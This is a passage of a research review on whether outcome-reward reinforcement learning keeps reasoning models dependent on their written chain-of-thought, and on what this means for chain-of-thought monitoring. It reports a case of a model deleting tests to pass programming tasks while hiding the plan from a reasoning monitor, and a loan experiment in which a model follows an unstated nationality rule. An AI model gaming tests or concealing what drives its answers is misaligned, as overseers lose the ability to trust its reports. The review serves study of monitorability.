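# Does reliance on chain-of-thought persist under reinforcement learning? Outcome rewards compared with training that internalises reasoning

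## Written reasoning, outcome rewards and internalisation

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Reasoning models are language models that write a passage of reasoning, called a chain-of-thought (CoT), before they answer. On a hard mathematics problem, the CoT can run to thousands of tokens. Developers produce this behaviour largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training updates the network's weights to make the successful attempts more likely.

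Outcome rewards score only the final answer, so researchers disagree about what happens to the written reasoning as training continues. The answer may still depend on the text, or the computation may move into the network so that it no longer does. AI companies read the chain of thought to detect misbehaviour, and this monitoring would be much less useful in the second case. A separate line of research deliberately trains models to reason without written steps, which provides a comparison.

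### The forward pass and its fixed depth

A language model produces each token with one run through its network, called a forward pass. Each token of the text so far enters as a list of numbers, a fixed stack of layers transforms these lists, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The model then samples one token from these probabilities. Within a layer, an operation called attention lets each position in the text use the numbers computed at earlier positions. The intermediate numbers are called activations. This design is called the transformer, and nearly all current language models use it.

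A transformer uses the same number of layers for an easy question as for a hard one. Each pass through those layers performs a huge number of operations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain that information moves up through the layers and on to later positions, and can get from a higher layer to a lower one only through the token that a pass produces. That token enters the next pass at the first layer, so the next pass can build on a result that took every layer to compute.

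To compute 12 × 34, a model that writes its steps might produce 12 × 30 = 360, then 12 × 4 = 48, then 360 + 48 = 408. By the time it reaches the final answer, both partial products are in the text and it only has to add them. A model that must answer immediately has to compute 360 and 48 in its activations and add them in later layers of the same forward pass. If it writes the answer digit by digit, the leading 4 depends on a carry from the tens column (6 + 4 = 10), so the model has to do most of the addition before it writes the first digit.

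A modern network can easily compute a product this small without written steps. Longer computations run into a limit, which complexity theorists have defined exactly for inputs of growing size. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), a transformer with constant depth and constant numerical precision can, without written steps, solve only problems in the class AC⁰, which simple logical circuits of fixed depth can handle. With T written steps, it can solve anything that a Boolean circuit of size T can. A proof in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) implies that a number of steps logarithmic in the length of the input adds little, while a linear number helps on inherently sequential problems. These theorems apply as inputs grow without bound, so they don't establish whether a particular model can solve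 a particular problem without written steps.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can carry out without passing through a readable intermediate step. To estimate it for actual models, they break the network into operations on at most two numbers each, so that a sum of n numbers counts as depth log₂ n, and then look for the longest path. Their upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models range from 4,490 (1 billion parameters) to 11,662 (27 billion). The bound depends on what counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that DiffusionGemma, which generates text through repeated refinement steps, has a bound 1.1 times that of the corresponding Gemma model if its intermediate states count as readable and 28.6 times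 if they don't.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) used a closely related measure in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* and found that depth in open-weight models mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly over recent years. They also point out that training a model to fold several written steps into one forward pass does not make the pass deeper. Any reasoning the model internalises must therefore fit into its existing layers.

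### What outcome-reward training changes

In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the choice of the next token, and a full response is a trajectory (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025, *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*). An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. When a program can check that answer, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

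A widely used algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used it to train a well-known family of reasoning models. For a question q, the current model writes a group of G responses, each with its own reasoning and answer; DeepSeek-AI took 16. A program compares each answer with the known solution, or runs the submitted code against test cases, and assigns a reward r, say 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how far the response did better or worse than its group:

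$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 succeed, or all 16 fail, no response stands out from the mean and the question supplies no reward signal. For every token t of every response i, the objective contains a term L. The update changes the weights θ so as to increase the average of these terms, taken first over the tokens of a response, then over the G responses and finally over the questions:

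$$L_{i,t}(\theta)=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{KL}$$

Here ρ is the token's probability under the updated weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. Making the token more likely increases the objective when the advantage is positive and decreases it when the advantage is negative. Clipping removes the gain from changing a probability too much in one update. The last term, with weight β, penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

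The advantage A_i has no token index, so every token in a response gets the same advantage. In a correct response to 12 × 34, the token 360 gets the same advantage as a stray "hmm" or a mistake that a later line corrects. The reasoning text gets no separate score. In process supervision, which *DeepSeekMath* also describes, a second model scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps from that point on.

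The training still affects the text. Korbak and colleagues note that it shapes the CoT indirectly, as it does activations, through its contribution to a rewarded answer. If writing 360 and 48 makes the correct answer, 408, more likely, responses with those steps appear more often among the successes, and the update reinforces them. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) point out that training rewards an accurate answer but doesn't reward the answer's dependence on the text. Both descriptions are right, because the objective favours the text while it is useful but contains no term that would keep it useful.

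In practice, training runs add a few terms to the outcome reward. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without prior demonstrations, giving equal weight to accuracy and to placing the reasoning between designated tags. For the later DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward for the share of words in the target language, which slightly reduced performance. Neither added reward depends on whether the reasoning is sound or whether the model uses it.

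### Training that removes the text on purpose

Explicit internalisation aims to remove the written reasoning, and the training method includes a way to do this without losing accuracy. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) describe replacing "horizontal" reasoning, word after word, with "vertical" reasoning through the layers. They first trained a teacher model to write out its steps. A student model then learned to answer from a selection of the teacher's activations, and a third network, the emulator, learned to predict those activations from the question alone. Finally, they joined the emulator and student and trained the pair on correct answers. On products of two five-digit numbers, for which the written method takes about 75 tokens, GPT-2 Medium reached 2% accuracy when trained to answer directly and 96% with this procedure.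 Other methods gradually delete the written steps. The GRPO objective has no counterpart to these techniques, since it gives an answer the same reward whether it comes after no text or a thousand tokens.

### Length, reliance, faithfulness and monitorability

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating several properties of a CoT as one. Length is the easiest to observe. During the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the average response grew steadily while accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This growth alone doesn't establish that the model came to depend more on the text, because a model can write five hundred tokens about 12 × 34 after it has in effect settled on the answer. Researchers call this post-hoc reasoning.

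Reliance is the degree to which the answer depends causally on the content of the written reasoning. Measuring it requires an intervention, such as changing 360 to 350 in the written steps and letting the model continue. If the model then answers 398, it was using that line. If it still answers 408, either it wasn't using the line or it corrected the error.

Faithfulness is how accurately the text describes what determined the answer. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that nobody can measure it directly, because that would require a full reading of the computation inside the network. They instead assess monitorability, which is how well a reader of the text can detect a given property of the model's behaviour. As proxies, they score legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether it contains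 the steps needed to reach the answer). Five reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, scored above 95% on both when solving hard problems.

Even when a CoT covers most of the steps and the answer depends on it, it can omit something that influenced the answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that makes a medical diagnosis. The model may need written steps to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but then take the patient's age into account within a single forward pass, without mentioning it in the text. In their experiments on a difficult diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers for which the CoT was necessary, and the text almost never mentioned that influence. A CoT can therefore be monitorable for some influences on the answer but not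 for others.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish between needing to reason in writing and merely tending to do so. A model that can produce the product 408 at once may still write out the partial products when allowed to, and its answer may then depend on them. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) gave early evidence for this distinction, finding that the extent of post-hoc reasoning varied considerably between tasks and did not correlate strongly with how much the CoT improved accuracy.

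### The reliance gap

The reliance gap measures how much written reasoning adds to a model's accuracy. It is accuracy with written reasoning minus accuracy when the model must answer immediately. The figures below are invented and describe one model before training and two possible results of that training.

| | With written reasoning | Answering at once | Reliance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
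| After training, run A | 80% | 15% | 65 points |
| After training, run B | 80% | 70% | 10 points |

Both runs show the same improvement in normal use. Nearly all of the improvement in run A depends on the written reasoning, whereas the model in run B has learned to solve most of the problems without writing out its reasoning.

Gaps as wide as run A's do occur. Liu and colleagues picked three puzzle tasks on which the model Qwen3-4B scored under 20% without a CoT and over 90% with one. But the gap compares what a model can do with and without a CoT, so run B does not show that the model ignores its CoT when it writes one. Run A also does not prove that 65% of the problems are beyond a single pass, since a model that has not practised answering immediately may do worse at it than its weights would allow. GPT-2 Medium's jump from 2% to 96% shows how much can depend on the training method. The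 gap is also an average over questions. Bürger and colleagues apply a stricter criterion to particular answers, and count the CoT as necessary only if the model would give that answer without it less than 1% of the time.

### Three histories with the same ending

If a trained model answers correctly and its answer no longer changes when its written reasoning is altered, it could have developed this behaviour in quite different ways.

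A model may not need its written reasoning after reinforcement learning for one of three reasons. First, the task may never have required the text. A model that could already multiply 12 by 34 directly before training does not need the partial products it writes, and reinforcement learning has not changed that. Second, the text may have mattered at the start, but training then taught the model a separate, direct method, such as memorising the product or using a regularity in the training problems that makes the steps unnecessary. Third, the model may once have computed 360 and 48 in writing and now compute them in its activations, still adding them to get 408. Only the third case is internalisation in the strict sense, because only there does the model still perform internally the computation it once wrote out.

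Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, applied RLVR to small models on 40 puzzle tasks. On tasks where the reasoning text had little effect by the end of training, training the model to answer directly brought similar gains in accuracy, so the text probably contributed little to learning. These tasks may never have needed the text, or the model may have learned to answer without it during training. The accuracy figures do not distinguish between these explanations, and they give no evidence that the model internalised the written steps.

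The distinction between a separate route and an internalised one isn't perfectly sharp either. Deng and colleagues note that once they train the emulator and student together, the internal process may depart from the teacher's, so even a method that aims at internalisation can produce a computation that the teacher never wrote. The terminology can also be confusing, because Liu and colleagues use "internalised reasoning" for any computation that a model carries out during its CoT without expressing it there, whether or not it was ever written down.

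Researchers disagree about which of these histories outcome rewards tend to produce. The view that dependence persists rests mainly on an argument from Korbak and colleagues that a hard enough problem needs more serial steps than one forward pass can hold, so the model has to keep using the text even though nobody scores it. Yu and colleagues argue that outcome rewards don't guarantee this dependence, and that the text can lose its influence on the answer wherever a direct route is good enough. A third view, which draws on work like that of Deng and colleagues, is that models seldom internalise a written computation unless someone designs the training to make them do so.

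## The case that outcome rewards keep models dependent on written reasoning

The argument for lasting dependence is that some problems take more sequential steps than a model can perform in one forward pass. As long as the training problems stay that hard, a model that stopped relying on written reasoning would lose reward. Supporters can cite complexity theory, a recent proof about how step-by-step reasoning arises, and what happens to the text in real training runs.

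### Computations too long for one forward pass

The AC⁰ limit on transformers without a CoT holds when numerical precision stays constant. If precision may grow with the logarithm of the input length, the limit rises to TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with threshold gates, which output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a CoT inside TC⁰. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) shows that the same limit holds even at precision far beyond what any real computer would use.

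A standard example of a problem that probably lies outside TC⁰ is finding the final order of five objects after a list of n rearrangements. A person would carry out the rearrangements one at a time and keep track of the current order. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* proves that constant-depth transformers can solve this problem only with a CoT. The proof assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, the class for circuits whose depth grows logarithmically and whose gates take a bounded number of inputs. Most complexity theorists believe this, but nobody has proved it. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives similar evidence that a transformer can't determine whether two points in a graph are connected without a CoT.

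Writing only a few reasoning steps doesn't help a transformer much. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) explains why when the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length. The model could then write only polynomially many texts, so a circuit of fixed depth can try them all in parallel, compute the model's next token at every point, and keep the one text that matches the model's predictions throughout. This argument doesn't apply to longer texts. With a polynomial number of steps, a transformer with an idealised form of attention can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

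These results describe inputs of growing length, while opaque serial depth gives a number for a particular network. Sheffield and colleagues approximate it for a standard transformer as

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\big)$$

where L is the number of layers, d the length of the list of activations at each position, and S the number of tokens in the context. A hypothetical model with 60 layers, d = 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling d adds only 240, and a context eight times as long adds 180. A thousand more tokens of written reasoning, by contrast, allow a thousand more forward passes in sequence, each about that deep.

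Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights but none of the quantities in this formula. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight CoT model with a depth above 17,000, and they observe that developers have instead added sequential computation through longer written reasoning. On this argument, a model that gets better at problems requiring long chains of steps must do so largely through its written reasoning.

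### Where the depth limit stops applying

Thousands of elementary operations in sequence allow a good deal of reasoning without written steps, so the limit affects only tasks that need more. The theorems don't establish where the limit lies for a particular trained model, and a deep network may not be able to use all its depth. The figures from Brown-Cohen and colleagues are upper bounds, and *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* analyses what a transformer could compute with suitable weights, not whether training can find those weights. For many practical tasks, the theory probably doesn't show either that written steps are necessary or that a model could do without them. A model trained mostly on such tasks could stop relying on the text and keep its reward.

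Even above the limit, the argument shows only that some of the computation has to pass through the text, not which steps the model writes or whether a reader could follow them. Sheffield and colleagues' measure counts a CoT as readable text even if it has become garbled during training, because they want developers to be able to calculate the measure before training begins.

The argument also assumes that results from the upper layers can return to the lower layers only through tokens. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before producing a token, which multiplies its depth by the number of loops. Feeding activations back into the network in place of tokens multiplies the depth by the number of reasoning steps. Sheffield and colleagues report that the CoT of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is substantially less monitorable than those of OpenAI's earlier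 models, and that some reporting suggests a looped design. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors. The cause of the lower monitorability remains unclear.

### Learning to take steps from a reward for the last one

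Depth results describe what a model could compute with text, but not whether a reward for the final answer would lead it to write useful steps. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) prove that it can for a task they call chain identification.

Each problem contains two separate chains of n points joined by arrows, for example 3→7→1→5 and 2→8→6→4. The model receives all the arrows in an arbitrary order, followed by a starting point, say 7. It then writes one point after another until it reaches one of the two end points, here 5 or 4. The reward is 1 if that end point is on the same chain as the starting point, and 0 otherwise. Writing 1 and then 5 earns the reward, and so does writing 5 immediately.

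A fixed-depth transformer can't reliably name the end point of a long chain without writing intermediate steps. It has to find the arrow from 7 to 1 before it can look for the arrow that leaves 1. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that no shortcut avoids this, assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. They show how to translate the problem of the five rearranged objects into chain identification, so a fixed-depth transformer that could always name the right end point at once would also solve the rearrangement problem, which contradicts the assumption. For any fixed depth, there is a chain length and a distribution of starting points for which the expected reward of answering at once stays below 1 by a constant amount. The limit remains even if the model can write a constant number of steps.

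Written steps make the task solvable, but the reward doesn't determine what those steps should look like. A model could go straight to the end of the chain, or it could step backwards most of the time and wander within the correct chain for any length of time before reaching the end. Both policies can earn a reward arbitrarily close to 1.

The main theorem shows that training leads to the direct walk. It covers a single-layer transformer with simplified attention that is initially slightly more likely to step forwards than backwards and has some chance of switching to the other chain. Given suitable training problems, the probability of a forward step rises to at least 1 − ε at every point of the text, for any ε above zero. The training time needed grows with n²/ε². The trained model also solves problems that start further from the end than those it trained on.

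### What the training data must contain

Suitable training problems must include some that start near the end of a chain. The proof explains this by splitting the model's success rate into two cases:

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-h)\,P(\text{correct}\mid\text{no jump}) + \tfrac{1}{2}h$$

Here h is the probability that the model makes at least one long jump, a move that changes its distance from the end of a chain by two or more. After such a jump, the model is equally likely to finish on either chain.

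Suppose an untrained model makes a long jump in 10% of its steps and otherwise moves forwards. If it starts three steps from the end, it arrives without a jump 73% of the time and earns an expected reward of 0.86. If it starts a hundred steps away, it does so about once in 38,000 attempts, and its expected reward is almost exactly 0.5. Jumping slightly less often noticeably raises the first reward but barely changes the second, so the long problem provides almost no training signal. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that if every training problem starts at least some fixed fraction of n from the end, the model's behaviour stays essentially unchanged for a training time that grows exponentially with n.

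They then tested the prediction on systems of arithmetic equations in which variables depend on one another. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model, and a second model that had learned from written solutions to easier versions of the task. Complexity measures how much reasoning a problem takes, and the test problems had complexity 15 for the first model and 20 for the second. The reward depended on the final answer and the output format.

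| Training problems | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Model with task-specific pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Only the test complexity | 52.9% | 43.15% |
| All complexities up to the test level | 96.2% | 84.77% |
| Only lower complexities (up to 10 and up to 17) | 91.6% | 78.68% |

A language model examined 100 correct solutions that the trained Qwen model produced for a version of the task where the relevant variables form a single chain. It judged that 98 of them traced the chain back from the target variable and then calculated the values forwards.

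This is good evidence that outcome rewards can produce orderly written reasoning without supervision of the steps, but weaker evidence that dependence on the text lasts. A single layer has no spare depth to carry out several steps internally, so the theorem doesn't cover a sixty-layer network that learns to write the steps and later skips some of them. The easy problems that the theorem requires are also the ones a deeper network could most easily answer without writing out steps. The examination of the 100 solutions showed that the text followed a sensible procedure, but nobody altered the steps to see whether the answer would change.

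### Longer responses and the length term in GRPO

In large training runs, models seem to make more and more use of their written reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew longer as its accuracy rose over 10,400 training steps. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this growth entirely to the model's own adaptation. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped.

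The jump is more informative than the gradual growth because it followed a deliberate change in how much the model could write. But a response that reaches the limit before giving an answer gets no reward, so part of the improvement may simply come from responses that now had room to finish.

The gradual growth has a competing explanation in the algorithm. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, trace it to the way GRPO averages over the tokens of each response. Each response i contributes to the GRPO objective the mean of its token terms L:

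$$\frac{L_{i,1}(\theta)+L_{i,2}(\theta)+\dots+L_{i,|o_i|}(\theta)}{|o_i|}$$

where |o_i| is the number of tokens in the response. In the earlier example with 4 correct responses out of 16, each wrong response had an advantage of −0.58. If a wrong response has 100 tokens, the division by |o_i| gives each token a weight of −0.0058. If it has 1,000 tokens, the weight is only −0.00058. Training therefore discourages each token of a long wrong response much less, and wrong responses tend to get longer. For correct responses the effect is reversed, since each token of a short one gets a larger positive weight.

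Liu, Chen and colleagues removed the division by length and the division by the standard deviation in the advantage, and called the result Dr. GRPO. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics with both versions. Responses grew in both runs while the reward was rising. After the reward levelled off, they kept growing with GRPO but largely stopped with Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO also gave much shorter wrong answers on the test problems, with no loss of accuracy. This suggests that the length term accounts for part of the growth, while another part accompanies real improvement.

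It is harder to say how much of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's growth in response length comes from the length term, because the objective in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each response as a unit and doesn't show a division by length. Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same division in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm whose definition doesn't include it, so the division may also contribute to the growth in other groups' replications.

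Removing the division doesn't always shorten responses, however. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, computes its objective over tokens instead of averaging within each response first. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), it consistently produced longer responses than GRPO, but not necessarily more accurate ones. How averaging affects length must therefore depend on other details of the training.

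Accuracy can also improve before responses get longer. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) applied similar training to machine translation and found that most of the improvement in quality came before step 400, when responses had not yet grown substantially. Some behaviour associated with long reasoning also appears before reinforcement learning. When Liu, Chen and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 mathematics problems, it already wrote words such as "wait" and "Aha" as it reconsidered its steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek-AI trained from that model, did this more often, but responses with such passages weren't necessarily more accurate.

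### More accurate reasoning

A stronger form of the argument relies on the quality of the text instead of its length. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, a paper at the ICLR 2026 conference, checked whether the written reasoning itself was correct. The usual measure, Pass@K, is the probability that at least one of K responses has the right answer. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, also requires that response's reasoning to be right. If G responses to a question include D that meet both conditions,

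$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1-\binom{G-D}{K}\Big/\binom{G}{K}$$

Suppose 4 of 16 responses have the right answer but only one of those reaches it by sound reasoning. Pass@4 is then 73%, while CoT-Pass@4 is 25%. The difference matters in competition mathematics, where the answer is often a small whole number that a model can get right by luck.

Wen and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it by RLVR on 17,000 mathematics problems. A smaller reasoning model judged each CoT several times. On ordinary Pass@K, the base model caught up with the trained one and then overtook it as K increased. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every K up to 1,024. Its lead was smaller on two easier problem sets, and it showed no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics questions. When Wen and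 colleagues trained a fresh copy of the base model to imitate the trained model's responses, the copy reached nearly the same accuracy as the trained model, which suggests that the text contained much of what the trained model had learned.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, gives a more modest account of what such training adds. He compared 20 released models with the models they were trained from, all of which already wrote long reasoning. Where the starting model often ran out of tokens, most of the change came from how often the trained model finished within the limit. Where the starting model had enough tokens, the trained model was right more often on problems that both could finish. Problems that the starting model never solved in eight attempts contributed at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. This fits the idea that outcome rewards mainly teach a model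 to make better use of its written reasoning. Some of that text may be dispensable, since an 8-billion-parameter model that Yang trained came to use half as many words like "wait" and "actually", with no change in accuracy on the problems it finished both before and after training.

Wen and colleagues also offer a theorem about why rewarding answers improves reasoning. Let α be the probability that a sound CoT leads to the right answer, β the same probability for an unsound one, and p the share of responses with a sound CoT. They assume that α is greater than β. The mean reward is pα + (1 − p)β, so with a large group of responses the average advantages are

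$$\mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{sound}]=\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},\qquad \mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{unsound}]=-\frac{p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With α = 0.9, β = 0.3 and p = 0.2, a sound CoT has an average advantage of +0.97 and an unsound one −0.24. GRPO then makes sound reasoning more likely, although the reward depends only on the answer.

This pressure weakens as accuracy approaches 100%. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, after 400 steps the model answered most training questions correctly almost every time. On the median question, the judge still found errors in the reasoning behind about 30% of correct answers. A group in which every answer is correct supplies no reward signal, so further training on those questions can't remove the errors.

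The theorem also assumes a link between the text and the answer. Both advantages are proportional to α − β, so training favours sound reasoning only while sound text leads to the right answer more often than unsound text. Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training, as the model makes fewer lucky guesses. But if the model learned a direct route to the answer, β would rise towards α, and the reward would no longer favour sound reasoning. Their judge can't detect such a change, because a derivation can be correct in every line and still have no effect on the answer. This is why Yu and colleagues measured causal importance separately in their 40-task study.

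## The case that outcome rewards let the dependence fade

Outcome rewards depend only on whether the final answer is correct. A model that can work out the answer from the question alone therefore gets the same reward whether it uses its reasoning text or ignores it, so some researchers expect dependence on the text to fade.

### One advantage for the text and the answer

Let q be the question, z the reasoning text and a the final answer. Training aims to increase the expected reward

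$$J(\theta)=\sum_{z,a}\pi_\theta(z,a\mid q)\,R(a)$$

where π is the model's probability of writing z and then a. The reward R depends only on a. The gradient of a probability π equals π times the gradient of log π, so the gradient of J is an average over the model's own responses. Subtracting a baseline from the reward, such as the mean reward of the other responses, leaves that average unchanged and turns R into an advantage A. The model writes the text before the answer, so the log-probability of a response splits into two parts:

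$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\big[\,A\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z\mid q)+A\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid q,z)\,\big]$$

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same decomposition token by token. GRPO adds clipping, averaging over tokens and a KL penalty, but the text and the answer still have the same advantage.

The text term reinforces the reasoning in successful responses, such as the lines 360 and 48 for 12 × 34. The answer term makes 408 more likely given everything before it, including the question. The model can achieve this by attending to 360 and 48 and adding them, or by attending to 12 and 34 and multiplying them. The objective does not penalise the model for using the second method, which ignores its text.

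Outcome rewards strengthen the direct route from question to answer mostly when the reasoning text is poor. For a single token, the derivative of log π with respect to the token's own score (the number that the network converts into a probability) is 1 − π. If 408 is one token, the model might give it a probability of 0.99 after a text that ends "360 + 48 =", so the derivative is only 0.01. After a text that contains no calculation, the probability might be 0.2. If the model happens to answer 408 anyway, the derivative is 0.8, eighty times as large. That text has no partial products to add, so the update can only strengthen a route from the question or a lucky guess. By the same formula, updates strengthen the direct route very little when the written steps are reliable.

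Multiple-choice questions make such successes common. A model that reasons badly can still pick the right option, and it then gets the same reward as one that reasons well (*Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling*, 2025). *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) reports that ordinary GRPO improved accuracy on multiple-choice questions about images and video but reduced how often the answer agreed with the written reasoning. Adding a reward for giving the same answer after the options were shuffled restored the agreement and raised average accuracy by 2.2 points on video questions and 1.5 on mathematics.

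*CLARity* (2025) also found contradictions after reinforcement learning. Some models ruled out every option in their reasoning and then chose one of them. However, the reasoning and the answer agreed much more often when the answer was correct, so contradictions may lower the reward somewhat, or they may be more common on hard questions. Even when the two agree, the model may not have relied on the reasoning to reach its answer.

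### When every response is correct

Suppose two models each answer 12 × 34 correctly in all 16 responses, and both always write 360 and 48 first. Only one of them needs those lines to reach 408. Every reward is 1, so the advantage formula divides 0 by 0, and according to *SCOPE-RL* (2026), standard implementations then set every advantage to 0. Both terms of the gradient are then 0, so the reward on this question no longer affects the text or the answer.

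The models differ once a response leaves out the steps. Suppose 1 response out of 16 does. The model that needs the steps gets that response wrong, so the response receives an advantage of −3.87 and each of the other 15 receives +0.26. The next update makes the omission less likely. The model with the direct route still answers 408, so all its advantages stay at 0 and nothing corrects the omission. Nothing would correct a wrong partial product or irrelevant text either, as long as the final answer was still 408.

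In that case, the response without steps has an advantage of 0, like all the others, so training neither encourages nor discourages leaving the steps out. The model's text for this question changes only through the KL penalty or updates on other questions.

All-correct groups become common as a model improves. If it answers a question correctly with probability p, all 16 responses in a group are correct with probability p¹⁶, which is 19% at p = 0.9 and 85% at p = 0.99. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls groups with identical rewards "silent" and describes how DAPO discards them and samples other questions instead. The discarded share grows during training but levels off, because the model still gets some questions right only some of the time. Some other algorithms compare each reward with a fixed number instead of the group's mean. With these, an all-correct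 group still produces an update, which reinforces whatever text the responses contain.

Support for the written steps can disappear well before groups fall silent. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, define a task-advantage ratio for each step a model might take:

$$\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{the model takes the step})}{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{the model does not take it})}$$

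They prove that training makes the step more likely if the ratio of the model's accuracy with the step to its accuracy without it is above 1, and less likely if the ratio is below 1. If a model is right 95% of the time when it writes the partial products and 10% of the time when it doesn't, the ratio is 9.5. Once it has learned to answer directly with 95% accuracy, the ratio is 1 and the reward no longer favours writing the partial products, although 56% of groups of 16 answers still contain a wrong one.

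The proof covers a simplified model that chooses among fixed skills and trains only on its correct responses, without a KL penalty. It therefore describes what happens to a written step when the model already has a skill that works without it, but doesn't establish that a model will acquire such a skill.

### Vestigial reasoning

A passage can remain in the CoT after it has stopped being useful if the reward neither encourages nor discourages it. Biddulph (2025), in the online post *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, compares such passages to vestigial organs. The model can learn to repeat a pattern that merely accompanied high reward early in training, and later training puts no particular pressure on the model to drop it.

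Biddulph describes a race between explicit and implicit reasoning. At first, a response that states the right consideration is more likely to reach the right answer, so training makes explicit reasoning more common. Meanwhile, the model may learn to take the same consideration into account within a single forward pass. When that works equally well, explicit reasoning no longer earns higher reward, and the mix of explicit and implicit reasoning stays roughly fixed from then on. That mix depends on how often the starting model reasoned correctly in writing and how hard the task is to learn without written reasoning.

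One of Biddulph's examples comes from OpenAI, which trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by deleting the tests. When a monitor penalised any mention of this plan, the model wrote long attempts at the real problem and then deleted the tests anyway. Biddulph speculates that the attempts were left over from an earlier stage of training, when the model was still trying to solve the problems. Because the penalty acted on the reasoning text, the example shows little about training on outcomes alone. His main evidence is an experiment in which the reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

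### The loan-approval experiment

Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Do models say what they learn?*, used GRPO to train a chat model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, to decide on loan applications. Each application gave the person's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. In the main run, the correct decision was to approve every Canadian and reject every American. The model wrote its reasoning and then a recommendation. It received up to 2 points for the correct decision and up to 1 point for following the format and giving a valid answer.

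The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and followed it in 99.5% of 2,000 new cases. Its reasoning never included nationality as a factor in the decision. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of responses, compared with 42.8% before training, and usually only where the model summarised the application.

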